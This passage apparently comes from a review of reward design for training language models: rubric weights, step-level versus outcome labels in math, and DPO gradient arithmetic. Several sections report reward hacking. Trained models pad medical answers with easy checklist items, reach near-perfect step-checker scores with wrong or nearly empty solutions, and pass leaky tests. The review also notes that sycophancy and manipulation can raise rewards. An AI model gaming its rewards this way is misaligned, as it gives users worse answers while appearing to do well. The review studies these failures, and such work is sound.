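A reward model that learned those three attributes beat one that learned only the good-or-bad verdict. Adding irrelevant attributes made little difference, but a model that had only the wrong attributes did much worse than the one trained on the verdict. So if the feedback form leaves out what people care about, part-by-part feedback can lose information that an overall verdict might reflect.

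Detailed instructions can also fail to improve an overall score. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct label responses in six ways and trained a smaller model on each set of labels. The table shows the average scores on five benchmarks, compared with 34.03 before this training.

| How the AI annotator scored responses | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| One at a time, no guidelines | 43.45 |
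| In pairs, no guidelines | 41.47 |
| In pairs, with general guidelines | 41.30 |
| In pairs, with an explanation | 41.75 |
| In pairs, with general guidelines and an explanation | 41.23 |
| In pairs, with detailed guidelines and an explanation | 40.33 |

The simplest method beat the most elaborate by 3.12 points, but about two of those points came from scoring responses one at a time, whereas all the versions with guidelines scored them in pairs. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where detailed guidelines lowered the result by 0.9 points. Another language model wrote those guidelines, so they may have emphasized the wrong things. The smaller model also never received separate scores for the parts. The study therefore gives reason for caution about adding checklists to an overall judgment, but it isn't evidence against part-by-part training.

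### What the marks cost

Estimates of the extra work vary a great deal.

| Material | Overall judgment | Part-by-part feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of a few sentences | About 6 minutes for six comparisons among four answers | About 6 minutes for one answer |
| Pairs of long answers | 419 seconds | 455 seconds, including the overall choice |
| Pairs of images | 53 seconds | 186 seconds for eight attributes |

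The first row is from Wu and colleagues, who paid about $1.65 for either task and conclude that detailed feedback costs no more. That is true per question, but the same money pays for preference labels on four answers or for detailed feedback on one answer, with a written correction.

In the second row, from CH-Wang and colleagues, the marks added only 9% to the time. Annotators highlighted about ten passages per pair and ticked nearly four reasons for each, or about 40 reasons in what looks like 36 extra seconds. That is too little time for all of the marking to have been extra work. Highlighting probably replaced some of the mental comparison needed to make an overall choice, as the researchers suggest when they note how hard that choice already was.

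Collins and colleagues asked about each attribute separately, and the answers together took three and a half times as long as an overall judgment. Distortion took 56 seconds, while most other attributes took about 20. Marks therefore seem to add little time when annotators already have to read carefully, but a lot when each mark is a new question.

How quickly a method produces training pairs is a poor guide to its value. CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that marking the good and bad parts of responses yields about ten pairs in roughly the time it takes to choose between two responses, but they caution against just counting pairs. Their results support this caution, since 277 revision pairs worked almost as well as 1,303.

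### Rubrics with weights in the open

Since 2025, many researchers have used rubrics as rewards. A rubric is a checklist of criteria, usually written for one particular prompt. A language model acts as judge and decides which criteria a response meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if response y meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. Language models wrote rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, usually with a reference answer to work from, and sorted the criteria into four categories. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. Anyone can read these priorities and dispute them, which isn't possible with the priorities behind a preference label.

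One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (the formula and the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3.

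Suppose one response applies the formula and uses the patient's data correctly, then recommends all 780 units at once. It meets one essential and one important criterion and scores 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. A response that recommends the safe dose of 150 units and nothing else scores 1.0/5.3, or 0.19. The dangerous response scores higher even though no criterion has more weight than the safe dose.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with these rewards. They also tried a version in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. This version did best, beating a judge without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Using the same rubric for every prompt did worse than writing one for each prompt, which fits Collins and colleagues' finding that the choice of attributes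 matters.

Some of the gain came from the reference answers. In a smaller experiment, training with a plain overall score reached 23.9% on HealthBench. This rose to 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer, to 35.9% with a rubric based on the reference, and to 32.0% with a rubric written without it.

The importance labels contributed little. A model trained without them scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric. Importance may still matter, because a judge that gives one overall score can weight the criteria itself. The published weights may therefore not be the ones that shaped the model.

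Even when criterion scores are combined in a fixed weighted sum, the stated weights may not have their intended effect. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that give each criterion a continuous score. It defines a criterion's gain, Δₖ, as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. The criterion's influence is its weight times its gain, wₖΔₖ. If the completeness score averages 20 points higher for complete responses, but the accuracy score averages only 5 points higher for accurate ones, perhaps because accuracy is harder to check, equal weights make completeness count four times as much as accuracy.

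Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain can make rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues tried this using the true answers, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. This is partly because a small gain often comes with a lot of noise, and dividing by the gain magnifies the noise. They had more success limiting how far any one criterion could separate two responses.

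### When easy points outweigh an essential one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that the problem in the bicarbonate example also occurs in training. Qwen3-4B, another small model, was trained on medical rubrics, and an AI judge scored its responses for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the response makes an emergency referral clear.

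| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, shorter responses | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training on the sum made the model cover more but answer less well. It responded to "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Each criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward however hard it is to meet, so the model can gain more reward by adding easy reminders than by getting a difficult decision right. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers and found that mentioning an extra checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it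 by only 0.9.

Changing the aggregation rule helped, but changing the weights didn't. In the grouped version, a response earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a rubric for the boiling-water question has three equally weighted criteria: explain the cause, give correct figures and offer cooking advice. A misses the second and B misses the third, so they tie at 2/3. If the first two criteria form a group, A also loses credit for its explanation because of its wrong figure, and its score drops to 1/3. B still scores 2/3.

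Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, but every version in the table stayed well below the untrained model's 54.1. A version that gave partial credit within each group did about as well as a stricter one, so these results don't show an advantage for a strict veto. The results also varied by subject. Grouping the original criteria helped little in science, and in creative and practical writing the ordinary sum improved appropriateness by 16 points.

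Other designs define the reward so that good parts of a response can't make up for certain failures. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *MetaRubric* (2026) weights criteria by four levels of severity, but shifts weight during training towards criteria the model keeps missing, within limits meant to preserve the original priorities. A weight can therefore be high because a criterion matters or because the model hasn't learned it yet.

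### Omissions, interactions and importance

B's main fault is that it contains no cooking advice, and an annotator can't highlight missing text. Wu and colleagues dealt with this by having annotators mark sentences in the source passages that the answer should have used. Of the marked sentences, 31% contained part of the answer, 42% major supporting information and 27% minor information. This works when a fixed set of passages limits what a complete answer could include, but a chatbot user's question usually has no such limit.

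Rubrics handle omissions better, because a rubric can include "offers cooking advice" before anyone writes a response. But a rubric covers only what its writer anticipated. In the medical study, the model lost no points for recommending a risky and unnecessary test, because the rubric had no criterion against it.

Interactions between parts are harder to record. Birnbaum's experiments suggest that a serious fault makes other merits count for less. But the reward from Wu and colleagues adds up the units, so A's cooking advice earns the same whether or not the boiling point is right. Their annotators also didn't check facts in text they had marked as irrelevant, so a claim that was both irrelevant and false got only one mark. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes a graph of dependencies between criteria, so that failing one can reduce the credit for another. Someone has to specify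 those dependencies, and marks on separate passages don't reveal them.

Even detailed feedback on parts of a response can reach the model as one number. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) notes that the training algorithm receives only the weighted total, not a separate signal for each criterion. A developer can use the rubric to see why a response scored 0.6, but the score used in training doesn't identify which sentence to change.

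An annotator's overall choice between two mixed responses gives some information about which faults matter more to her. The highlights don't record this, and in the revision chains a wordy phrase and a dangerous error each produce one training pair. A researcher with both highlights and overall choices could estimate how much each kind of fault lowers a response's chance of winning, and whether a factual error reduces the value of a liked passage. CH-Wang and colleagues collected both kinds of data, but 277 responses with 145 liked passages are probably too few to estimate the second effect.

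## Step-by-step labels in mathematical reasoning

Part-by-part labels are easiest to test in mathematics, because a final answer is either right or wrong, and each step usually is too. A solution can reach the right answer despite a false step, or a wrong answer after many correct steps. In either case, researchers can see exactly what a label on the whole solution missed.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, found that mismatches between the correctness of the steps and the final answer are common. They judged each step in about 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, separately from the final answer. Half of the 388 solutions with right answers contained at least one wrong step. In solutions with right answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were right. These figures are approximate,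 since the researchers found no wrong step in 18 of the solutions with wrong answers.

### Three solutions to one problem

Suppose a café sells 40 coffees a day at $3 each and 20 teas a day at $2 each, and is open Monday to Friday. The question is how much money it takes in a week, and the answer is $800. Bold marks the false steps in three invented solutions.

| Step | Solution P | Solution Q | Solution R |
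|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Coffee per day | 40 × 3 = 120 | 40 × 3 = 120 | **40 × 3 = 150** |
| 2. Tea per day | 20 × 2 = 40 | 20 × 2 = 40 | 20 × 2 = 40 |
| 3. Total per day | 120 + 40 = 160 | 120 + 40 = 160 | 150 + 40 = 190 |
| 4. Days | **A week has 5 days** | It opens 5 days a week | It opens 5 days a week |
| 5. Total per week | 160 × 5 = 800 | **160 × 5 = 750** | 190 × 5 = 950 |
| Outcome label | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
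| First error | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 1 |

Q and R get the same outcome label, although Q goes wrong only in its last line. The label shows only that the first error is in one of five places, so marking that place adds at most 2.3 bits of information. P's outcome label is worse, because training on it rewards a model for claiming that a week has five days.

Labeling the steps in R presents another problem. The arithmetic in step 3 is correct, but the café doesn't take $190 a day. Annotators need a rule for steps that follow correctly from an earlier mistake.

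### Similar answers, different reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, and it used grade-school problems. Annotators saw each problem with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake in a model's attempt, meaning a step that stated something false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. Only 21 of 91 candidates qualified as annotators. After cleaning, the data covered 1,560 solutions and 9,856 steps.

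The researchers compared models that learned from final answers alone with models that learned by imitating human-written solutions. The researchers also count this imitation as process supervision. Each model made 96 attempts at each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. The last column covers only solutions with the right answer.

| What the model learned from | What picked the solution | Wrong final answer | Right answer, wrong step |
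|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of supervision were nearly equal in final-answer accuracy. They differed much more in reasoning errors, which a developer who checks only final answers would miss.

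The last two rows come closest to isolating the effect of step labels, and their results barely differ. One reason is that the reward model trained on outcomes had largely learned to check steps. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer itself. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where false steps seldom lead to right answers. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate step labels, because the step-trained reward model started from the outcome-trained one and so learned from both kinds of label.

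The reasoning-error rates are noisy. For the first row, the rate is 7.9% if both raters must find an error and 31.7% if one is enough, so the raters disagreed about roughly a quarter of the solutions. In a sample of the training data, however, annotators agreed about the first error 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. The cleaning removed annotators who often disagreed, which raises the 92% figure. Errors that don't change the final answer may also be harder to agree on, since some readers would accept "a week has 5 days" as loose wording.

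### Step labels on harder problems

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with competition problems, a stronger model and far more labels. The team collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. To qualify, labelers had to match the researchers' judgments on at least 75% of the screening questions. The labelers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so they wouldn't favor one way of reaching it.

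Labelers marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable and made progress, neutral if it was sound but made no progress, and negative otherwise. The neutral label also covered ambiguous steps, which let the researchers put off deciding how to treat them. For almost all the data, labelers stopped at the first negative step.

Stopping at the first mistake avoids the question that solution R raises and makes the comparison with outcome labels fairer. Both kinds of label show that a bad solution contains a mistake, and step labels add only its location. They also take similar work, because someone who can't check the final answer has to look for the first mistake either way. But the rule ignores any later merit, such as R's correct tea income. A newer grading prompt, in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026), relaxes this rule. A language model reports the earliest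 error, then later errors only if they are new and independent, each with a severity from 1 to 5.

Lightman and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of many solutions to each problem, then checked the final answer. The reward model trained on step labels picked a right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On 234 newer exam questions, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote.

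This large-scale comparison varied more than the type of label. The outcome-trained model learned from 100 random solutions per problem, a set about ten times larger than the step-labeled one, with no overlap between them. The researchers had filled the step-labeled set with persuasive solutions that ended in wrong answers, because their reward model learned the most from these. As a result, only 14.2% of the solutions in that set were correct, although 73.1% of the labeled steps were. Training the outcome model on that set alone would have put it at a disadvantage. Outcome labels also came from checking final answers, so a solution like P counted as correct.

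A small-scale experiment dealt with these problems by replacing the human labelers with the large step-trained reward model. For identical sets of solutions, the researchers produced three kinds of label:

- step labels from the large reward model, up to the first error
- one label per solution from the same reward model, "correct" only if every step passed
- one label per solution from checking the final answer

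Small reward models trained on step labels did best at every dataset size. Models trained on the second kind of label did better than those trained on the third, which shows that rewarding solutions like P hurts performance. The first and second kinds of label came from the same judge, so the gap in their results shows the value of knowing where the error is.

This is strong evidence that marking where errors occur helps, but it has limits. The judge was a model, which is probably more consistent than a group of people. The test scored only the final answers, so it didn't measure reasoning errors. The researchers used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

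The two founding studies are easier to reconcile than they seem. Lightman and colleagues point out that in their results, a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison the DeepMind team made. Outcome labels are also less useful on harder problems, because when most attempts contain an error, learning that another one failed adds little information.

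### Step scores still need an aggregation rule

A step-trained reward model produces one score per step, but choosing between two solutions requires one score for each. The DeepMind team built the rule into the labels, since their reward model predicts whether everything so far is correct. Lightman and colleagues instead multiplied the step scores, treating them as probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_H

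The product of p_t over all H steps estimates the chance that the whole solution is correct, where p_t is the probability that step t is correct. The minimum p_t, which is the score of the weakest step, was also tried.

Suppose a reward model gives 0.98 to every sound step in P and Q, 0.60 to P's claim about the week, and 0.10 to Q's bad multiplication. A fourth solution, S, is correct throughout but uses an unusual method, so each of its five steps gets 0.85.

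| Rule | P | Q | S | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.44 | P |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.85 | S |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | P |
| Maximum | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.85 | P or Q |

The product and the minimum can rank two solutions differently when one has a single doubtful step and the other has mild doubt spread over many. Three steps at 0.85 reduce the product about as much as one at 0.60. The product also penalizes length, because five steps at 0.98 give 0.90 and twenty give 0.67, while the minimum is 0.98 in both cases. In the OpenAI experiments, the choice hardly mattered. With neutral steps counted as positive, the product scored 78.2% and the minimum 77.6%, a difference of three problems.

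How step scores are combined matters more when the labels don't directly measure whether a step is correct. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoided human labeling by having a model complete each partial solution several times and using the share of completions that reached the right answer as the label. A sound early step can get a low label because the model often makes mistakes later, so a low score is weak evidence of an error. With these labels, using the maximum step score to rate a solution beat using the minimum by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points for three models on grade-school problems. When the label recorded only whether any completion succeeded, the minimum did better by 1.1 to 2.2 points.

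In principle, a proof requires every step to hold. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process with 99% accuracy at each step. On average, 99 steps are correct, but all 100 are correct only about 37% of the time. Training that maximizes the number of correct steps can therefore produce reasoning that is mostly correct but still invalid.

### Whether outcomes contain enough information

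Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that process supervision has no large statistical advantage. In their setting, each step earns a reward, and the outcome label R is the total. The learner sees only totals and looks for step rewards that reproduce them, by minimizing this sum over all labeled solutions:

Σ ( r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R )²

Here s_h is the situation before step h, a_h is the step taken, and r is the estimated reward. The learner then trains on the estimates as if an annotator had supplied them. With n labeled solutions, the estimated value of a new model is off by at most a constant times

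H^(3/2) × √( C × log(N/δ) / n )

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the permitted chance of failure. C measures coverage, discussed below. If C stays the same, moving from 5 steps to 20 requires 64 times as many labels. That is expensive, but exponential growth would be far worse. Doubling the labels for every added step would require over 32,000 times as many.

Totals can reveal the scores of individual steps, even though an estimate could be 2 points too high on one step and 2 too low on the next without affecting the total. The proof relies on different routes passing through the same position. If many openings lead to that position and many endings follow it, the errors before and after it can't cancel in every combination.

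The coverage assumption is that the labeled data include the situations and steps that the new model will produce. C is the largest ratio of how often the new model takes a particular step in a particular situation to how often that combination appears in the data. Suppose each solution has 20 steps with two options each, the data contain random choices, and the new model always takes the first option. If a situation is a position in the chain, C is 2. If a situation includes everything written so far, the new model's last step appears in that situation in only one of every 2²⁰ solutions in the data on average, so C is about a million.

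Language models are in the second case, because every new word depends on all the text before it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they extend their result to DPO. At the level of single words, their coverage term essentially becomes coverage of whole responses. (Their extension to preference labels has another cost, which is that the bound grows exponentially with the range of possible total rewards.)

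Their step rewards also differ from the labels in the original experiments. P and Q each contain four correct steps out of five, but P's outcome is right and Q's is wrong, so the outcome can't be the sum of the step labels. The theorem concerns how well a model scores on outcomes, and it doesn't guarantee that outcome labels would reveal P's false step. The DeepMind models differed most on this kind of error. The OpenAI small-scale result doesn't contradict the theorem, since a method can be far from the statistical limit.

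Later theory is less favorable to outcome labels in long chains. In Emadi's model, each step multiplies the detectable difference between good and bad earlier steps by a factor η, so the signal from a step k places before the end shrinks in proportion to ηᵏ. In his example of a chip factory with η at 0.85, 10,000 final tests provide information about roughly the last 47 stages, and ten times as many tests would add only about 14 more. He places his setting outside the earlier theorem because the theorem's coverage term grows exponentially with length. The size of η for real reasoning remains an open question. Emadi tested his predictions on language models with grade-school problems, which have short solutions, averaging 4.5 steps in Wang and colleagues' data.

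*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a milder gap. When no step is redundant, process supervision needs fewer examples by a factor of H / ln H, or about 6.7 for 20 steps. If an annotator has to judge all 20 steps of each example, process supervision still takes about three times as many judgments as outcome supervision. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show that outcome rewards often suffice when a model gathers its own data, but they also construct a problem with only two steps where outcome rewards require exponentially more samples than step rewards.

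### Learning to check steps from outcomes

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that better methods can extract more from outcome labels. Its method, TIPS, has a language model write out a check of a solution, label each step, and then judge whether the solution is correct. Training rewards only the final judgment, but it also reinforces careful step checks because they tend to lead to correct judgments.

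The table shows scores on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step or confirm that there is none. Every row except the last two starts from the same 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.8 |
| AutoPSV, 3,200 outcome labels | 28.6 |
| AutoPSV, 197,000 outcome labels | 45.3 |
| TIPS, 3,200 outcome labels | 77.7 |
| Older 7-billion-parameter model trained on OpenAI's step labels | 56.5 |
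| 72-billion-parameter model trained on automatic step labels | 78.3 |

AutoPSV learns step scores from outcomes without writing out its reasoning. TIPS scored 49 points higher with the same number of labels, so the method made a large difference. A version of TIPS built on a model designed for longer reasoning reached 85.2. But the model could already check steps fairly well before it was trained on outcome labels, presumably because it had seen a lot of worked and corrected mathematics. The labels improved an existing skill, which is a weaker result than teaching the model from outcomes alone what a valid step is.

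### Training against a step checker

Rewards based on checkable final answers have become standard for training the model that writes the solutions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes outcome rewards as simple and scalable but uninformative about individual steps, and process rewards as richer but expensive and open to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

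In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on competition problems using only scores from step-level reward models. The scores became nearly perfect while the answers remained almost always wrong. The problems were very hard for a model of that size, so low accuracy alone proves little, but the scores should have stayed low too. One reward model led to elaborate, flawed reasoning. The other, which scored a solution by its weakest step, led to very short answers that avoided errors by containing almost nothing.

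Other papers support this. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) finds that a very small model trained only on step rewards often contradicted itself, although each piece of its reasoning could look plausible. *VeriGate* (2026) describes it as problematic to rely on step-level reward models for the main reward, because they learn from imperfect labels and the trained model can exploit their mistakes. These results are compatible with the OpenAI study, because a checker can be good at choosing among solutions from a model that wasn't trained on its scores and still fail once a model is trained to maximize them.

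Labels based on checkable outcomes can also be wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a programming study, found that 8.82% of rewarded attempts passed the training tests but failed stricter ones. About half of those attempts were wrong, and the rest mostly reflected faults in the tests.

A common compromise keeps the final answer as the main reward and adds limited credit for steps. Xie and colleagues have a language model match each item on a problem-specific checklist to one step. They compare that step's score with the scores for the same step in other attempts, and add the difference to the reward for the final answer. Compared with giving the whole response one checklist score, their method raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 3.57 percentage points for Qwen3-8B. On a set of competition problems, the share of attempts with a right answer and no wrong steps rose from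 34.5% to 46.7%. The method changes several things at once, so locating the errors may not account for all of the gain.

Formal proof offers a stricter check where it is available. *VeriLogic* (2026) trains a model on logic problems and rewards it for correct final answers and for proofs that software accepts. The software doesn't check every sentence of the accompanying explanation, so a valid proof can still come with a bad explanation.

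### Grading a whole proof

Many proof problems have no final answer to check, and competition judges give partial credit. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a test from 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They inserted errors into correct proofs to match particular deductions on a scale from 0 to 7. A flaw in a fundamental step lost extra marks because it undermined later parts that would otherwise have earned credit. A grader that marks each part separately and adds up the marks would miss this extra deduction.

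Two human experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 language models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. MABGrader, the paper's own method, uses a model to generate an argument for each of the eight possible marks and then to rate repeatedly how fair the arguments are, with more attempts for the most promising marks. It improved on the best previous method by 26.4% on a chance-corrected measure of agreement.

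Experts agree much more when they only have to decide whether a solution is right. Ospanov and colleagues cite about 90% agreement for competitions with right-or-wrong marking. So even in mathematics, people agree less about how heavily to penalize a flaw than about whether there is one.

### From proofs to open-ended answers

The finding most likely to apply to prose as well is that locating errors helps, but the rules for using those locations apply less well. A false step in a proof can invalidate everything that depends on it, but A's wrong figure in the boiling-water pair doesn't make its explanation false. An annotator who stopped at that figure would also never reach the cooking advice. Annotators who label spans or sentences of prose therefore usually cover the whole response.

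Taking the product or minimum of the step scores makes sense for a proof because every step has to hold. Suppose a checker scores A's explanation at 0.95, its boiling point at 0.10 and its cooking advice at 0.90, and scores B's explanation at 0.95. B scores much higher under both rules and loses nothing for leaving out the cooking advice. For ordinary answers, these rules would reward saying less, much like the reward model that encouraged nearly empty solutions.

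Outcome labels also give less information about the parts when the parts don't determine the outcome. Fan and colleagues prove that their guarantee weakens as the outcome depends less on the parts. When they applied TIPS to tasks such as web research and customer service, average accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points, and one model got worse on one task. In conversation, a bad step can even improve the outcome label, since Uesato and colleagues note that manipulating users may raise their reported satisfaction.

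Most sentences in an open-ended answer are neither errors nor clear progress. They are true but long-winded, or useful to some readers and obvious to others. In the OpenAI study, these would be neutral steps, and counting neutral steps as good rather than bad changed the result by less than a point. When a thorough answer is compared with a concise one, the same choice could determine which wins.

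## How training spreads one label over a whole response

Most preference data don't label individual passages or steps, so a training algorithm has to apply each preference label to the whole response. This is easiest to see in DPO, because its loss leads directly to a formula for how training affects each word.

### The gradient of one comparison

Suppose the annotator prefers A in the boiling-water pair. The DPO loss for this label is −log σ(m), where m = s(x, A) − s(x, B) is the gap between the two scores. Three facts give us the gradient, which determines how training changes the model:

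1. If m rises by a small amount, the loss falls by σ(−m) times that amount.
2. The reference model is frozen, so m changes only through β log π_θ(A | x) and β log π_θ(B | x).
3. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

Each training step therefore moves the model's parameters in the direction

β σ(−m) × [ Σ ∇ log p(token of A) − Σ ∇ log p(token of B) ]

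where ∇ log p is the parameter change that raises a token's log-probability fastest.

The factor in front is the same for every token in the pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, explains that the factor is larger the more wrongly the model ranks the two responses. Before training, m is 0 and the factor is 0.5β. It drops to 0.12β once A leads by 2 and would be 0.88β if B led by 2.

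The formula doesn't depend on whether a passage is good. A's wrong boiling point gets the same positive weight as its cooking advice. B's correct explanation gets a negative weight, even though B probably lost because of what it left out.

Tokens with equal weights can still get different pushes, because the push on a token's logit (the raw score that the network converts into a probability) is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. A word that the model gave a 99% probability gets a push of 0.01, while a wrong figure that it gave 20% gets 0.8. The wrong figure could therefore get one of the strongest pushes in the response just because its probability was low.

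Text that the responses share can cancel out. If A and B open with exactly the same sentence, its terms appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sentence has no net effect. If they explain the same point in different words, their terms cancel only partly.

### What cancels over many pairs

Thousands of labels together might separate A's merits from its faults, which a single label can't do. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small DPO step makes a response more likely if the response's actual win rate is higher than the win rate implied by the model's current scores. The size of the change is proportional to the difference.

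The same reasoning applies to a feature that appears in many responses, such as a wrong figure. At the start of training, every pair has the same weight. If the feature responds to training in the same way wherever it appears, the net effect on it depends on how much more often it appears in chosen responses than in rejected ones. An error found in 60% of chosen responses and 70% of rejected ones becomes less likely, even though most chosen responses contain it. This helps explain why flawed chosen responses can be useful. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports surprisingly strong gains from training on pairs of weak responses, although some kinds of difference between the two responses produced no gain.

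The same arithmetic can reinforce something that every annotator dislikes. In the invented data below, each of 100 pairs has a fuller response and a thinner one, and wrong figures are more common in the fuller responses.

| Which response has a wrong figure | Pairs | Fuller response wins | Wrong figures in chosen responses | Wrong figures in rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fuller one | 40 | 28 (70%) | 28 | 12 |
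| Only the thinner one | 15 | 13 (87%) | 2 | 13 |
| Both | 10 | 8 (80%) | 10 | 10 |
| Neither | 35 | 28 (80%) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 77 | 40 | 35 |

A wrong figure always makes a response less likely to be chosen here. Having one lowers the fuller response's win rate from 80% to 70%, and the fuller response wins more often when only the other response has one. But 40% of chosen responses contain a wrong figure and only 35% of rejected ones do, so the first training step makes wrong figures more likely. To reverse this, annotators would have to choose the fuller response in at most 25 of the 40 pairs in the first row, instead of 28.

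A five-point difference can have a large effect. When exactly one response has a wrong figure, that response wins 30 times and loses 25 times, a ratio of 1.2. If the model could change only how often it gives wrong figures, and training continued until the loss stopped falling, training would multiply the odds of a wrong figure by 1.2^(1/β). With β at 0.1, this factor is about 6.2, which would raise the rate of wrong figures from 37.5% to 79%. With β at 1, the rate would rise only to 42%. Real training usually stops much earlier, and real models can change many things at once.

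### A fault that travels with a valued quality

A model that can score completeness separately from accuracy should eventually correct the mistake. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the table with both features gives completeness a weight of about +1.4 and a wrong figure a weight of about −0.5. In training, the correction starts once the model predicts that fuller responses win more than about 60% of the time. Only one response has a wrong figure in 55 of the pairs, and that response wins 30 of them. At 60%, the model would also predict 30 wins (24 of the 40 pairs where the response with the wrong figure is fuller, and 6 of the 15 where it is less full). Above 60%, it predicts more than 30, so training on the same labels lowers the score for wrong figures.

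Both a reward model and DPO can learn this in principle, since they use the same kind of loss, though neither can separate features that always occur together. Kim and colleagues show that RLHF and DPO also share an ideal solution, but the two methods differ in which responses they evaluate. DPO learns only from the responses in its dataset, and its loss doesn't determine how the model behaves on other responses. In RLHF, the reward model scores new responses as the language model writes them. With the fitted values, a full and accurate answer would score 1.4 and a full answer with a wrong figure 0.9, so training would favor the accurate one even if no annotator had seen anything like it. This argument is based on how the methods work, and it would take an experiment to show how much the difference matters in practice.

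A reward model can correctly count something as a fault and still make it more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition. For weak optimization,

change in how often a trait appears ≈ Cov(trait, reward) / β

where the covariance is over the starting model's responses and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from that model. For a trait that is either present or absent, this means that training makes it more common if responses with the trait have a higher average reward than responses without it.

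In the table, two-thirds of the responses with a wrong figure are fuller ones, so their average reward is 1.4 × 2/3 − 0.5, or 0.43. Only 40% of the responses without a wrong figure are fuller ones, but their average is higher, at 0.56, so training would make wrong figures rarer. If a wrong figure lowered the reward by 0.3 instead of 0.5, the first average would be 0.63 and training would make wrong figures more common. Even then, stronger optimization would eventually make them rarer, since the highest-scoring answers are both full and accurate, provided the model can write them.

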